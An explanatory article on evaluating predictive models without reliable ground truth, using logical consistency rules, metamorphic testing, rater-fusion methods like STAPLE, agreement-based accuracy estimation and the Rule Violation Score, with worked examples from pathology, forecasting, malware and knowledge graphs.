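# Judging predictions by logical consistency with prior knowledge when no clean ground truth exists

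## Evaluation when the right answers are missing

People usually evaluate a predictive model by comparing its outputs with answers they already trust. For many tasks, no such answers exist, or the available ones contain mistakes. One alternative is to test whether the predictions agree with one another and with what people already know about the subject. Some of the work on this approach comes from pathology.

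Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides. A scanner turns a slide into an image of up to billions of pixels, and a model colours in the parts it classifies as tumour. If the model colours in a patch of bare glass, it has made an error, because a tumour is tissue and there is no tissue there. This is true even if two pathologists disagree about where the tumour ends, or if no pathologist has looked at the slide yet.

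How much background a model is given also affects how well it works. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, studied models that cut a slide into patches, give each patch a weight (its "attention") and combine the patches into one verdict for the slide. Each model could use only a fixed number of patches per slide. A standard measure of how well a model ranks tumour slides above the others rose from 0.758 to 0.839 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) when the researchers took background into account in choosing patches, rather than picking them at random from the same pool. A whole-slide label doesn't identify the part of the slide that led to a verdict. If a model called a slide "tumour" because of its bare glass, and the slide did contain a tumour somewhere else, the verdict would match the label and count as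 correct.

Separating tissue from bare glass doesn't require a pathologist. In *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms*, Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues (2026) note that simple methods can often do it, such as thresholding, which sorts pixels by a cut-off in brightness or colour. But among 27,272 slides of prostate biopsies, thresholding found no tissue on 116 where a trained model did find some. Tissue filters can also fail on blurred areas, because blurred tissue loses the colour and texture that such filters rely on. The filter that Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) built for *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* threw out 41.4% of the area that annotators had marked as out of focus. On a blurred slide, a filter may therefore classify tissue as background, and a correct tumour mark there could look like a mistake.

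### Gold labels and the measures built on them

A gold label is a label that evaluators trust enough to treat as the right answer. The standard accuracy metrics all measure how far predictions depart from gold labels.

Take a detector for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence model for basal cell carcinoma* gives its results on 124,619 tiles, the small squares into which software cuts a slide. The detector marked 3,862 tiles that did contain cancer (true positives) and 483 that did not (false positives). It missed 360 tiles with cancer (false negatives) and correctly left 119,914 unmarked (true negatives). Three measures follow from these counts:

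| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of marked tiles that contain cancer | 3,862 / (3,862 + 483) = 0.889 |
| Recall | Share of cancer tiles that the detector marked | 3,862 / (3,862 + 360) = 0.915 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.902 |

Accuracy, the share of all tiles classified correctly, is 0.993. This is less impressive than it sounds because cancer is rare among the tiles. A detector that never marked anything would have an accuracy of 0.966 and a recall of zero.

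Forecasts need a different measure, because a forecaster gives a probability and the event then either happens or doesn't. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives 0.8 to an event that happens and 0.3 to one that doesn't, the squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.065. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

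Without the labels or the outcomes, nobody can compute any of these numbers.

### Five ways for the truth to be missing

Sometimes the right answers exist but cost too much to collect. Detailed annotation of whole slides is expensive, so test sets stay small. Moutselos and Maglogiannis examined a benchmark for detectors of folds, blur, pen marks and air bubbles. It had 24 test slides, but four of them held 70% of the annotated pixels that counted towards the score, so it was statistically equivalent to about six slides. Software built on language models has the same problem on a larger scale. A small change in wording can change the output, and Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, estimates that confidence often requires tests on millions of inputs, which is often more than anyone can feasibly label.

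Labels can also exist but be wrong. *Validation of the practicability of logical assessment formula for evaluations* (Yang and Bu, 2023) used two sets of expert labels for breast tumours. One set included many non-tumour areas, and the other missed many tumour areas. Such errors can lower a model's score for correct predictions. In the artefact benchmark, annotators often left pen marks outside the tissue unlabelled, so correctly detecting one of those marks counts as a false positive.

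Evaluation is harder when people dispute the right answer or cannot define it. Two experts may draw different boundaries around the same tumour without either making a mistake, and an open-ended question put to a language model may have several acceptable answers. Yang (2021), in *Logical Assessment Formula and Its Principles for Evaluations with Inaccurate Ground-Truth Labels*, even allows for tasks in which accurate labels do not exist.

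Nobody knows the right answer to a forecast when it is made. Waiting usually reveals the answer, but not always. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of bail. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime, no one will find out whether the suspect would have committed it.

Finally, people may be unable to judge whether an answer is right. Chess programs play far better than people. An evaluator can still have a program play whole games and count its wins, but if the program rates a single position as slightly better for White, no human can say whether that rating is right.

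These situations call for different remedies, since buying more labels can fix a shortage but cannot settle what a tumour boundary is. They also differ in whether a right answer exists. Fluri and colleagues assume that one exists but is unknown, while Yang does not assume that anyone can define it precisely. Predictions about a target with disputed borders can still be checked against the undisputed cases on either side. For example, bare glass on a slide falls outside the tumour under every definition a pathologist would accept, however blurred the tumour's edge may be.

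### Where "logical rationality" comes from

The phrase appears in *Handling Noisy Labels via One-Step Abductive Multi-Target Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020). The task was to train a model to segment *Helicobacter pylori*, that is, to mark the pixels that show this stomach bacterium, a major factor in gastric cancer. On the slides, which measured about 40,000 by 40,000 pixels each, the bacteria look like black dots scattered among other things that are easy to confuse with them. The researchers judged it almost impossible for experts to label the bacteria accurately by hand, so they drew rough polygons around the affected areas, which is much quicker but includes a lot that is not bacteria.

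The researchers had bad labels, but they also had some prior knowledge, which they wrote down as three statements: the bacteria lie in luminal areas (the open spaces within the stomach lining), they look like black dots, and there is an obvious change in shade between a bacterium and its surroundings. Together with the polygons, these statements suggest that pixels outside the polygons are most probably not bacteria and that dark, sharply edged spots inside them most probably are. A model that marks those outside pixels as bacteria or misses those spots contradicts what the researchers had good reason to believe. Their logical assessment formula turns such contradictions into scores for what they called the "logical rationality" of a model's outputs.

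Logical rationality is the degree to which predictions agree with prior knowledge about the true answer, regardless of their accuracy. Prior knowledge here means what people accept about the domain before they see the model's predictions. "Rationality" describes only the outputs, not how the model arrived at them.

Yang later gave a formal proof that the scores reflect logical rationality. The proof links eleven if-then premises, one of which states that consistency with some characteristics of the true target reflects logical rationality. That premise is nearly the definition of logical rationality, so the proof mostly spells out what the term means. It gives no evidence that a logically rational prediction is likely to be accurate. A model that never marks tumour anywhere obeys the bare-glass rule perfectly but misses every tumour. The rule also would not have helped the skin cancer detector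 much. The researchers traced only 2% of its 483 false positives to slide or scanning artefacts, so bare glass could account for about ten at most. They traced the rest to tissue, such as hair follicles and inflamed areas.

### Two kinds of check and their common form

The checks so far compare predictions with outside knowledge, but predictions can also be compared with each other. Fluri and colleagues imagined a model that, three years before the 2026 World Cup, gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning it. The same model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. We can't tell which from the inconsistency alone, whereas when a model marks a tumour on bare glass, we know that the mark is wrong, provided that the glass really is bare.

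Pathology also has checks of this second kind. Turning an image patch upside down does not change the tissue in it, so a model's answer should stay the same. In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) took patches that a prostate cancer model had classified correctly, so its F1 started at 1.0, and flipped or rotated them. F1 fell slightly but stayed above 0.97 in every dataset. Although they had gold labels, they could have spotted the changed answers without them.

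Fluri and colleagues give a form that covers both kinds. Let x₁, …, xₙ be inputs and y₁, …, yₙ the right answers to them, which may be unknown. A rule then says:

If P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) must hold.

The rule is that if a relation P holds between inputs x₁, …, xₙ, then a relation Q holds between their correct answers y₁, …, yₙ. To test a model f, an evaluator finds inputs for which P holds, which a person can verify, and checks whether Q holds for the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). If Q fails, the outputs violate the rule and at least one of them is wrong, because Q would hold if every f(xᵢ) equaled yᵢ.

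In the football example, x₁ is the question whether Argentina wins the tournament and x₂ is the question whether it survives the group stage. P is the condition that a yes to x₁ guarantees a yes to x₂, and Q is the condition that the probability given for x₂ is at least as high as the one given for x₁. (For forecasts, the "right answer" is best read as the probability an ideal forecaster would give with the same information, because every forecast other than 0 or 1 differs from the actual outcome.) The bare-glass check has the same form with a single input. P is the condition that the patch contains no tissue, and Q is the condition that its label is not tumour.

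This formulation makes the two kinds of check look less separate, because comparing forecasts with each other still requires outside knowledge, here of how the World Cup works. The argument also requires a rule that always holds. If a rule only usually holds, as with the dark spots inside the polygons, a violation is grounds for suspicion but not proof by itself.

### Older roots in software testing and judgement research

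Software engineers have used rules of this form since the 1990s. A "test oracle" is their term for whatever determines whether a program's output is correct, and the "oracle problem" is the lack of one. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) lists expected outputs that are unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. These cases overlap a good deal with the five situations above.

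Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs without an oracle. In one example, a program finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links work in both directions. It returns a path from c to a that runs through d and b and has length 34. This is hard to verify in a large network, but the distance from a to c must also be 34, and the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Chen and colleagues had put a faulty line in the program, and running it on these other pairs of points exposes the fault. They called the method "metamorphic" because new test cases evolve from old ones.

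Using relations saves work because, as Terragni points out, an engineer writes each relation once and can then apply it to any number of inputs. The relations are less reliable for ordinary language, because a paraphrase can change a sentence's meaning and two different answers can both be acceptable. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, checked 937 violations by hand and found that around 60% were real faults.

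The psychologist Kenneth Hammond drew a related distinction between research that tests human judgements for coherence, meaning agreement with logic and the laws of probability, and research that tests their correspondence with fact. Someone in a rainless desert who says every morning that the chance of rain is 0.9 and the chance of no rain is 0.1 is coherent, since the two add up to 1, but inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.81. Hammond complained that researchers who tested coherence tended to form a low opinion of human judgement, while those who tested correspondence tended to form a higher one, and that nobody could reconcile the findings without first noticing that the two groups had measured different things.

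## Choosing between a logical criterion and other substitutes for gold labels

Like the desert forecaster, a model can be coherent and wrong, so an evaluator who wants to know how accurate a model is should first look for a substitute that estimates accuracy itself. Several methods do this without a full set of gold labels, but each rests on an assumption. A logical criterion is most useful where those assumptions fail, or where the evaluator wants to find particular mistakes and not just measure average accuracy.

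### Buying a few gold labels

Suppose a model has made a million predictions and experts can check 200 of them, chosen at random. If 160 are right, the estimated accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 6,100 labels.

A statistical correction can give a more precise estimate from the same 200 labels. A cheaper judge, such as a student or another model, first marks all million predictions and approves 85% of them. On the 200 that the experts also checked, the cheaper judge approves 172 and the experts approve 160, so the judge's approval rate is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 85% gives a corrected accuracy of 79%. If the judge and the experts disagree on only 20 of the 200, the margin of error shrinks to about 4.3 points. The correction works even if the judge is biased, but the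 margin widens if the judge's verdicts have little to do with the experts'.

This method assumes that the experts are right and the sample is random, but it assumes nothing about the model, so it is usually the best option when it is available. The sample still has to contain enough of the cases of interest. Only 3.4% of the skin cancer tiles in the earlier example contained cancer, so 200 random tiles would include about seven with cancer, too few to estimate recall reliably. An evaluator can address this by sampling suspicious tiles more heavily and weighting the results to compensate. The same labels can be used to test whether a logical score tracks accuracy.

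Labels from one dataset can sometimes help estimate a classifier's accuracy on another. Yang describes a method by Deng and colleagues that alters a labelled test set in many ways, records the classifier's accuracy on each altered copy, and fits a regression that predicts accuracy from image statistics. The regression then estimates accuracy on new, unlabelled images. The quality of that estimate depends on how closely the artificial alterations match the real differences in the new images.

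### Estimating a hidden truth from several raters

When several people have labelled the same images but no single person's labels can be treated as gold, STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation; Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004) can combine their outlines. It jointly estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the object and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of the object's pixels that the rater marks. Specificity is the share of all other pixels that the rater leaves unmarked.

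The algorithm starts with a guess at each rater's quality and uses it to compute the pixel probabilities. It then re-estimates each rater's quality from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

Suppose rater A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, raters B and C have 0.7 for both, and the prior probability that a pixel is tumour is 0.5. Only A marks the pixel as tumour. If the pixel is tumour, the chance of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855. If it isn't, the chance is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. The probability of tumour is therefore 0.0855 / (0.0855 + 0.0245), or 0.78, even though two of the three raters left the pixel unmarked.

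Multiplying the three chances is valid only if the raters err independently. According to the documentation of ITK, an open-source toolkit for medical images, STAPLE accounts for systematic biases in how experts behave. It can correct for one rater who draws wider outlines than the rest, but if all the raters learned to draw wide outlines, the estimated truth will also be too wide and they will all look accurate.

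A high score under STAPLE means that a prediction is close to a weighted consensus. *Improved Estimation of Cardiac Function Parameters* used the method to combine several outlines of the heart's left ventricle and calculated each outline's sensitivity and specificity against the combined one. The consensus depends on who drew the outlines. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* provides separate STAPLE outlines for experts and non-experts, so a model could score well against one and badly against the other.

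### Grouping items that share an answer

In some fields, it is hard to find the right answer for an item but easy to tell that two items must have the same answer. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021), in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, give the example of identifying a malicious file's family, the set of programs derived from the same source code. An expert can take ten hours or more to fully analyze one file. But a program called peHash can quickly compute a fingerprint from a Windows file's metadata, and unrelated files very rarely share a fingerprint.

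Joyce and colleagues call the resulting grouping an "approximate ground truth refinement". All the files in a group should belong to one family, although nobody knows which, and two groups may belong to the same family. Suppose that ten files share a fingerprint and a classifier puts seven of them in one family and three in another. Whatever the right family is, at most seven of the ten answers are correct. Let R₁, R₂, … be the groups, let C₁, C₂, … be the sets of files to which the classifier gave the same name, and let m be the number of files. Then:

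accuracy ≤ (1/m) × Σₖ maxᵢ |Cᵢ ∩ Rₖ| + e/m

The sum adds up, across groups, the size of the largest block of files that the classifier kept together. The last term allows for up to e files in the wrong group. The rule that two files with the same fingerprint must share a family is a logical check in the P-and-Q form, but here the violations also put an upper limit on accuracy.

Joyce and colleagues applied the formula to AVClass, a popular tool that turns the verdicts of many antivirus programs into one family name. On 1,048,567 files, allowing for 10,000 grouping errors, the ceiling was 0.895. The same ceiling applies to recall, which here measures how well the tool keeps each family together. AVClass's developers had reported recall above 0.895 on three of five older test sets, and as high as 0.983 on one. Joyce and colleagues suspect that those results overstate the tool's performance.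 Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because the older sets contained different files.

The grouping also gives a lower bound on precision, which here measures how well the tool keeps different families apart. The bound was only 0.229, while the lowest precision in the older tests was 0.879. It is loose because peHash leaves many related files in separate groups. In the extreme case of one file per group, the upper bound on accuracy would be 1, which is correct but uninformative.

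The allowance for errors needs supporting evidence. Joyce and colleagues chose about 1% partly because of an earlier test of peHash. In that test, 604 of some 32,000 groups had conflicting antivirus labels, but manual analysis found no unrelated files in any of those 604. They acknowledge that estimating this error rate takes labelled data. They also warn against using the bounds to compare models of different kinds. A classifier that relied on the same metadata as peHash would keep the files in each group together and get an upper bound near 1, however many families it confused.

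### Inferring accuracy from agreement

An evaluator with no raters but several models can work out how accurate the models are from how often they agree, if their errors are independent.

Take two classifiers that answer yes or no, with accuracies p and q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to:

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

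The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two classifiers give one equation with two unknowns, so the method needs at least three. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If u, v and w stand for the values of 2p − 1 for A, B and C, then:

uv = 0.48, uw = 0.32, vw = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives u² = 0.64, so u = 0.8. Then v = 0.6 and w = 0.4, which gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% without using any gold labels.

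But u² = 0.64 has another solution, u = −0.8, which makes the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. These usually wrong classifiers would agree with each other exactly as often as the usually right ones, so the evaluator has to assume that the classifiers do better than chance. That assumption is normally safe, but it may not be on questions that exploit a common misconception.

Shared errors distort the estimates more. Suppose all three classifiers misclassify the same 10% of items and err independently on the rest, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Their true accuracies over all items are then 81%, 72% and 63%. The shared mistakes count as agreement, so the agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, and the formula returns accuracies of about 90%, 83% and 74%. Every estimate is at least nine points too high. Three copies of the same bad classifier would agree on everything and get an estimated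 accuracy of 100%.

A fourth classifier helps a little because it gives six agreement rates for only four unknown accuracies, so the evaluator can check whether the equations are consistent. Some kinds of shared error would produce a bad fit, but four identical classifiers, which share every error, would fit perfectly.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical rules to this approach. Its main data came from NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Some categories exclude each other (nothing is both a city and an animal), and some contain others (every cat is an animal). If the classifiers together indicate that a phrase names a city, and one classifier labels it an animal, that classifier has probably made an error. The method looks for the combination of error rates and true answers that least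 violates a weighted list of such rules, along with the rule that a classifier with a low error rate is usually right.

Rules like these can help exclude the solution in which every answer is reversed. One of the datasets had seven mutually exclusive categories. If every answer about Paris were reversed, it would no longer be a city but would be a bird, a fish, a mammal, a country, a lake and a river at the same time.

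Platanios and colleagues tested the method on 553,940 noun phrases with six classifiers. The gap between estimated and true error rates was 0.152 with the seven exclusive categories and 0.180 with a larger set of eleven, while the best rival methods had gaps of 0.229 and 0.291. They call this figure a mean but define it as a sum over the classifiers. Only a sum fits the abstract's claim that the estimates are "within a few percent" of the truth, because it works out to about 2.5 and 3 percentage points per classifier, whereas a mean would be 15 and 18 points. The method also had the smallest gaps on data with no logical rules, so the rules can't explain its whole advantage.

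Logical rules don't remove the problem of shared errors either. If every fish classifier accepts "whale" and every mammal classifier rejects it, the classifiers agree with each other and break no rule.

### Whether there is a truth to estimate

These methods all assume that a right answer exists and can be estimated, as do Fluri and colleagues. An error is then a difference between the output and that answer.

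Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, starts by assuming that no true target exists in the world as a "universally accessible object". This wording conflates a target that exists but that nobody has access to, such as the exact value of a chess position, with one that may not exist, such as the sharp edge of a tumour. Yang presents the assumption as a modelling choice rather than a discovery, and allows people to adopt it even when a target does exist.

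In the earlier paper on the logical assessment formula, Yang objected that STAPLE and the grouping method both need a precisely definable truth. The objection seems weaker against the grouping method, because two nearly identical files belong together wherever an analyst sets the boundaries between malware families.

Yang replaces the single true target with several inaccurate ones, each containing some of the facts about the true target, and scores a prediction by its consistency with them. The definition still mentions an underlying target, but Yang calls this a formal reference only, and the algorithms never use it.

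Yang (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, tested this on a bicycle lane in a single street photograph. Yang, who was unfamiliar with the task, drew four imprecise masks of the lane. Pixels inside all four masks counted as lane, and pixels outside all four as not lane. The score excluded the rest, apparently about an eighth of the picture. After 620 rounds of training, a neural network made 53 errors on the 1,333,622 scored pixels. Its overlap with the area inside all four masks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rounded to 1.0.

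This near-perfect score is very little evidence that the network can find bicycle lanes, because Yang used the same photograph and the same four masks to train the network, select its best version and score it. Yang presents the study as a proof of concept and acknowledges that one image can't support general conclusions. More images wouldn't fix a second problem, which is that Yang decided to count the outlines of cyclists as part of the lane. If all four masks follow that decision, a network that leaves the cyclists out will lose points, although a traffic engineer might well prefer its answer.

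"Error" means something different here than it does for Fluri and colleagues. If no right answer exists, a contradiction between two outputs shows that nobody can accept both, but not that either is false. An output can be wrong only by conflicting with what all the targets share. Yang doesn't always follow this usage. The bicycle study says the hand-drawn labels cover part of the actual lane and "erroneously" include other areas, which makes sense only if there is an actual lane.

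The same difficulty affects attempts to validate the approach. Yang's principle is that scores from inaccurate targets approximate conventional evaluation with accurate ones, reasonably well on difficult tasks and less well on easy ones. Testing this requires accurate targets. Yang also ran a synthetic experiment that generated inaccurate targets by sampling randomly around a hidden structure, more closely at each of four stages. Success meant that the system ended up close to the hidden structure, so the experiment had a true target that the experimenter knew. Yang concedes that the design partly fixed the growth of human understanding in advance.

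Some tests would avoid this. An evaluator could hold out one rater and test whether the scores predict that rater's preferences, or check whether two separate panels rank the models in the same order. These tests measure reliability, and a panel with a shared misconception would pass them. An evaluator could also check whether acting on the outputs improves results, such as by reducing relapses among patients, but that requires ground truth about relapses. Yang's assumption is therefore workable as a policy for evaluating without a single authority, but it can't support the claim that the scores approximate accuracy.

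The bare-glass rule is a less radical option for disputed targets because it relies only on cases that every acceptable definition settles. The bicycle study's scoring works the same way, except that it uses four masks made by one non-expert in place of all the acceptable definitions.

### Matching the method to what is missing

A logical criterion has practical advantages over the other substitutes. It works with a single model, whereas the agreement method needs at least three, and it doesn't need a panel of raters. It also identifies the predictions that conflict. But in most cases it gives no estimate of accuracy, so an evaluator who can afford gold labels for a random subset should usually get them as well.

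| What is missing | Methods that suit it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Labels cost too much | Gold subset with statistical correction; grouping | A random sample; a grouping with few errors |
| Labels contain mistakes | Gold subset; STAPLE if there are several raters; logical criterion | Experts who can settle the answer; raters with independent errors; sound rules |
| The answer is disputed or undefinable | Logical criterion on undisputed cases; several inaccurate targets | Agreement that reflects more than a shared habit |
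| The outcome is not yet known | Logical criterion now; Brier score later | Rules that link the forecasts; outcomes that people will observe |
| People cannot judge the answer | Logical criterion; agreement between models | Rules that people can verify; models with independent errors |

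## Writing rules and counting how often predictions break them

The reliability of a logical criterion depends on its rules. Before scoring a model, an evaluator has to collect candidate rules, separate those that always hold from those that usually do, decide whether a fact missing from the data counts as false, and test the rules on trusted data. This test matters because a bad rule produces violations that look just like a model's mistakes.

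### Where rules come from

Some rules follow from definitions or common knowledge. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 such rules for an existing set of 22 driving videos. Annotators had drawn a box around each road user and traffic light and labelled it from a list of 41 agents ("cyclist"), actions ("turn left") and locations ("pavement"). Of the rules, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as a traffic light that is both red and green. Others limit an action to the agents that can perform it, so anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two rules require every box to have an agent and every agent other than a traffic light to have a location. Together, the rules reduce the possible label combinations from about 2.2 trillion to just under five million.

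The researchers left out the rule "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because it describes how people ought to behave. A model that marks a pedestrian as crossing elsewhere may well be right.

Rules can also come from physical law. In *PoseBusters*, Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023) used such rules to check docking programs, which predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits inside a protein (its "pose"). The PoseBusters software checks, among other things, that the molecule's bonds have plausible lengths, that its aromatic rings are flat and that its atoms do not overlap with the protein's.

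Programs can also mine rules from data by searching for patterns that usually hold among known facts. Mining yields hundreds of rules with little effort, but some are odd. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) uses 509 rules mined from FB15k-237, a collection of general facts about people, places and organisations, and one of them derives a team's location from a place of birth.

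### Trying the rules on known data

Physical laws have no exceptions, but checking a pose against them requires numerical cut-offs, which Buttenschoen and colleagues chose by looking at real structures. They allow bond lengths up to 25% outside the expected range, and all but one of the drug molecules in two sets of crystal structures pass. For the energy of a molecule's shape, earlier researchers had proposed a limit of 7 times the average of alternative shapes, which about 5% of real molecules in a large database would fail. Buttenschoen and colleagues raised the limit to 100 times the average, and only one structure in each of their two sets fails. Their overlap check also tolerates some overlap, because an earlier survey had found clashing atoms in 81 of 305 high-quality crystal structures.

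Loose cut-offs like these rarely fail a good pose, but they let some strained ones through. A check that passes the trial run can still go wrong on an unusual group of cases. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) found that PoseBusters can report a clash when a drug binds to a metal ion. The atoms really are that close together, but the check flags them because it uses the sizes of neutral atoms.

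When known data break a rule, either the rule or the data may be wrong. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only the rules that every gold label in their videos satisfied, so that the rules and the labels would agree. They therefore dropped a sound rule, that nothing can move towards the camera car and away from it at the same time, because some incorrect labels broke it.

*ROAD-Waymo* (2024), which introduced a larger dataset of American streets, adapted the earlier rules into a set of 251, restored the "towards and away" rule, and instead treated every violation as a possible labelling mistake. Annotators corrected the labels and ran the check again, four times in all, until no violations remained. They fixed the annotations of 6,276 tubes (a tube is the series of boxes that follows one object through a video). The labels may still contain mistakes that none of the rules can detect, such as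 a van labelled as a car.

### Hard rules, soft rules and missing facts

Delplanque and colleagues give an example that shows why hard and soft rules need different treatment. Alice is known to be Bob's mother and Daniel's sister, and Christopher is known to be Bob's father. The task is to predict whose wife Alice is. One model predicts Christopher and another predicts Daniel. The right answer is Emmanuel, so accuracy measures treat both predictions as equally wrong, but the hard rule that siblings are not spouses excludes Daniel.

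Christopher is the wrong answer, but it breaks no hard rule and obeys the soft rule that a child's mother and father are married to each other. The right answer breaks that soft rule, so it is more useful to compare how often predictions break it with how often known facts do.

Before counting anything, the evaluator also has to decide what a missing fact means. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing fact is false. If a company's payroll is complete, for example, anyone not on it is not an employee. Most collections of facts have gaps, and under the open-world assumption a missing fact is unknown. A contradiction then requires a known fact incompatible with the predicted one. If the records list Ann as Cal's sister, a prediction that she is his aunt contradicts them.

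The closed-world assumption penalises a model for gaps in incomplete data. The open-world assumption avoids this, but someone has to list which relations are incompatible. That is simple for family relations. FB15k-237 has 237 relations, so Delplanque and colleagues generated the list automatically, counting two relations as incompatible if they never held between the same two things in the data. This is another form of closed-world assumption. For example, if nobody in the data was born and buried in the same city, the method would count those two relations as incompatible.

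### The Rule Violation Score

Delplanque and colleagues combine these choices in the Rule Violation Score. It needs known facts, a model's predictions and a list of rules, but no gold labels for the predictions.

One such rule is that if X is Y's sister and Y is Z's father, then X is Z's aunt. Replacing X, Y and Z with names, such as Ann, Ben and Cal, gives what logicians call a grounding. The rule applies if Ann is Ben's sister and Ben is Cal's father. The data may then confirm the conclusion (they list Ann as Cal's aunt), contradict it (they list her as his sister) or leave it open, in which case the calculation excludes that grounding.

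For each rule r, the dataset contradiction rate is the share of decided groundings that the known facts contradict:

dᵣ = contradicted / (confirmed + contradicted)

The prediction contradiction rate, pᵣ, is the same fraction for groundings that contain a prediction. The evaluator adds each prediction to the known facts, counts the confirmed and contradicted groundings that contain it, and removes it before adding the next. The evaluator then sums the counts over all predictions and computes a single fraction from the totals.

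By default, a rule is hard if dᵣ is 0 and soft otherwise, though a user can declare a rule hard despite contradictions in the data. The score for a hard rule is nᵣ, the number of contradicted groundings that involve a prediction, and the ideal is 0. The score for a soft rule is pᵣ / dᵣ. If known facts contradict a rule 1% of the time (dᵣ = 0.01) and predictions contradict it 3% of the time (pᵣ = 0.03), the score is 3.

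Two averages summarise the results:

hard-rule score = Σ σᵣnᵣ / Σ σᵣ

soft-rule score = Σ Wᵣ(pᵣ / dᵣ)

The weight σᵣ is a hard rule's importance, which is 1 unless a user changes it. The weight Wᵣ is a soft rule's share of all decided groundings that involve predictions. If one soft rule has 900 such groundings and a score of 1, and another has 100 and a score of 3, their weighted average score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

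### Experiments with the score

Delplanque and colleagues applied the score to models that fill in missing facts in FB15k-237 and in Family, a collection of about 20,000 kinship facts. The usual accuracy measure for this task is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A model gets 1 for a question if it ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the MRR is the average of these scores.

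| Dataset | Model | MRR | Hard-rule score | Soft-rule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | AnyBURL | 0.973 | 5.89 | 2.24 |
| Family | CompGCN | 0.912 | 426 | 38.1 |
| Family | UniKER | 0.874 | 62.5 | 16.3 |
| FB15k-237 | ExpressGNN | 0.49 | 5.60 | 0.97 |
| FB15k-237 | CompGCN | 0.33 | 47.7 | 0.99 |
| FB15k-237 | AnyBURL | 0.32 | 1.1 | 0.98 |

CompGCN is a neural network without explicit rules. On the Family dataset, it ranks answers better than UniKER, which combines a similar kind of model with rules, but CompGCN's hard-rule score is about seven times as high. The 426 is an average per hard rule, not a total. On FB15k-237, CompGCN and AnyBURL are almost equally accurate, but their hard-rule scores differ by a factor of more than 40.

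The dataset contradiction rate also exposes bad rules before anyone runs a model. The researchers added a deliberately poor rule to Family: if Y is X's son, then X is Y's father. Known facts contradicted it in 46.7% of decided cases, because X is often the mother. On FB15k-237, known facts contradicted 88% of decided cases for the rule that a place containing another is also its administrative parent. For some mined rules, they contradicted every decided case. These rules may be worthless, but the automatic list of incompatible relations could also have produced some of the contradictions.

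A third experiment used French property sales. Its four soft rules state that two properties of the same type, in the same postal code and year, should have similar prices per square metre. The first column of numbers gives the dataset contradiction rate, and the other two give each model's score.

| Property type | dᵣ | GraphSAGE | Rel-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.019 | 0.732 | 0.915 |
| Apartment | 0.203 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
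| Outbuilding | 0.257 | 1.28 | 0.857 |
| Industrial | 0.141 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| All | | 1.17 | 0.91 |

GraphSAGE, a neural network, predicted prices more accurately than Rel-LLM, which adds a language model (mean absolute error 31.9 against 40.5). Rel-LLM had the lower overall score, but mainly because of outbuildings, and a buyer interested in houses would rank the two models the other way. GraphSAGE's average of 1.17 is only possible if outbuildings carry more than half the weight.

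### Problems with the design

A soft-rule score below 1 means that the predictions break the rule less often than the known facts do. Delplanque and colleagues treat this as better than a score of 1, but if the test cases resemble the known ones, a perfect model would score about 1, because the true answers would break the rule about as often as the known facts do. A score far below 1 may mean that the model exaggerates the pattern. Known industrial properties broke the price rule 14.1% of the time, while both models' predictions broke it only about 0.2% of the time, possibly because the models predict something near the middle of the local price range and miss the unusual properties.

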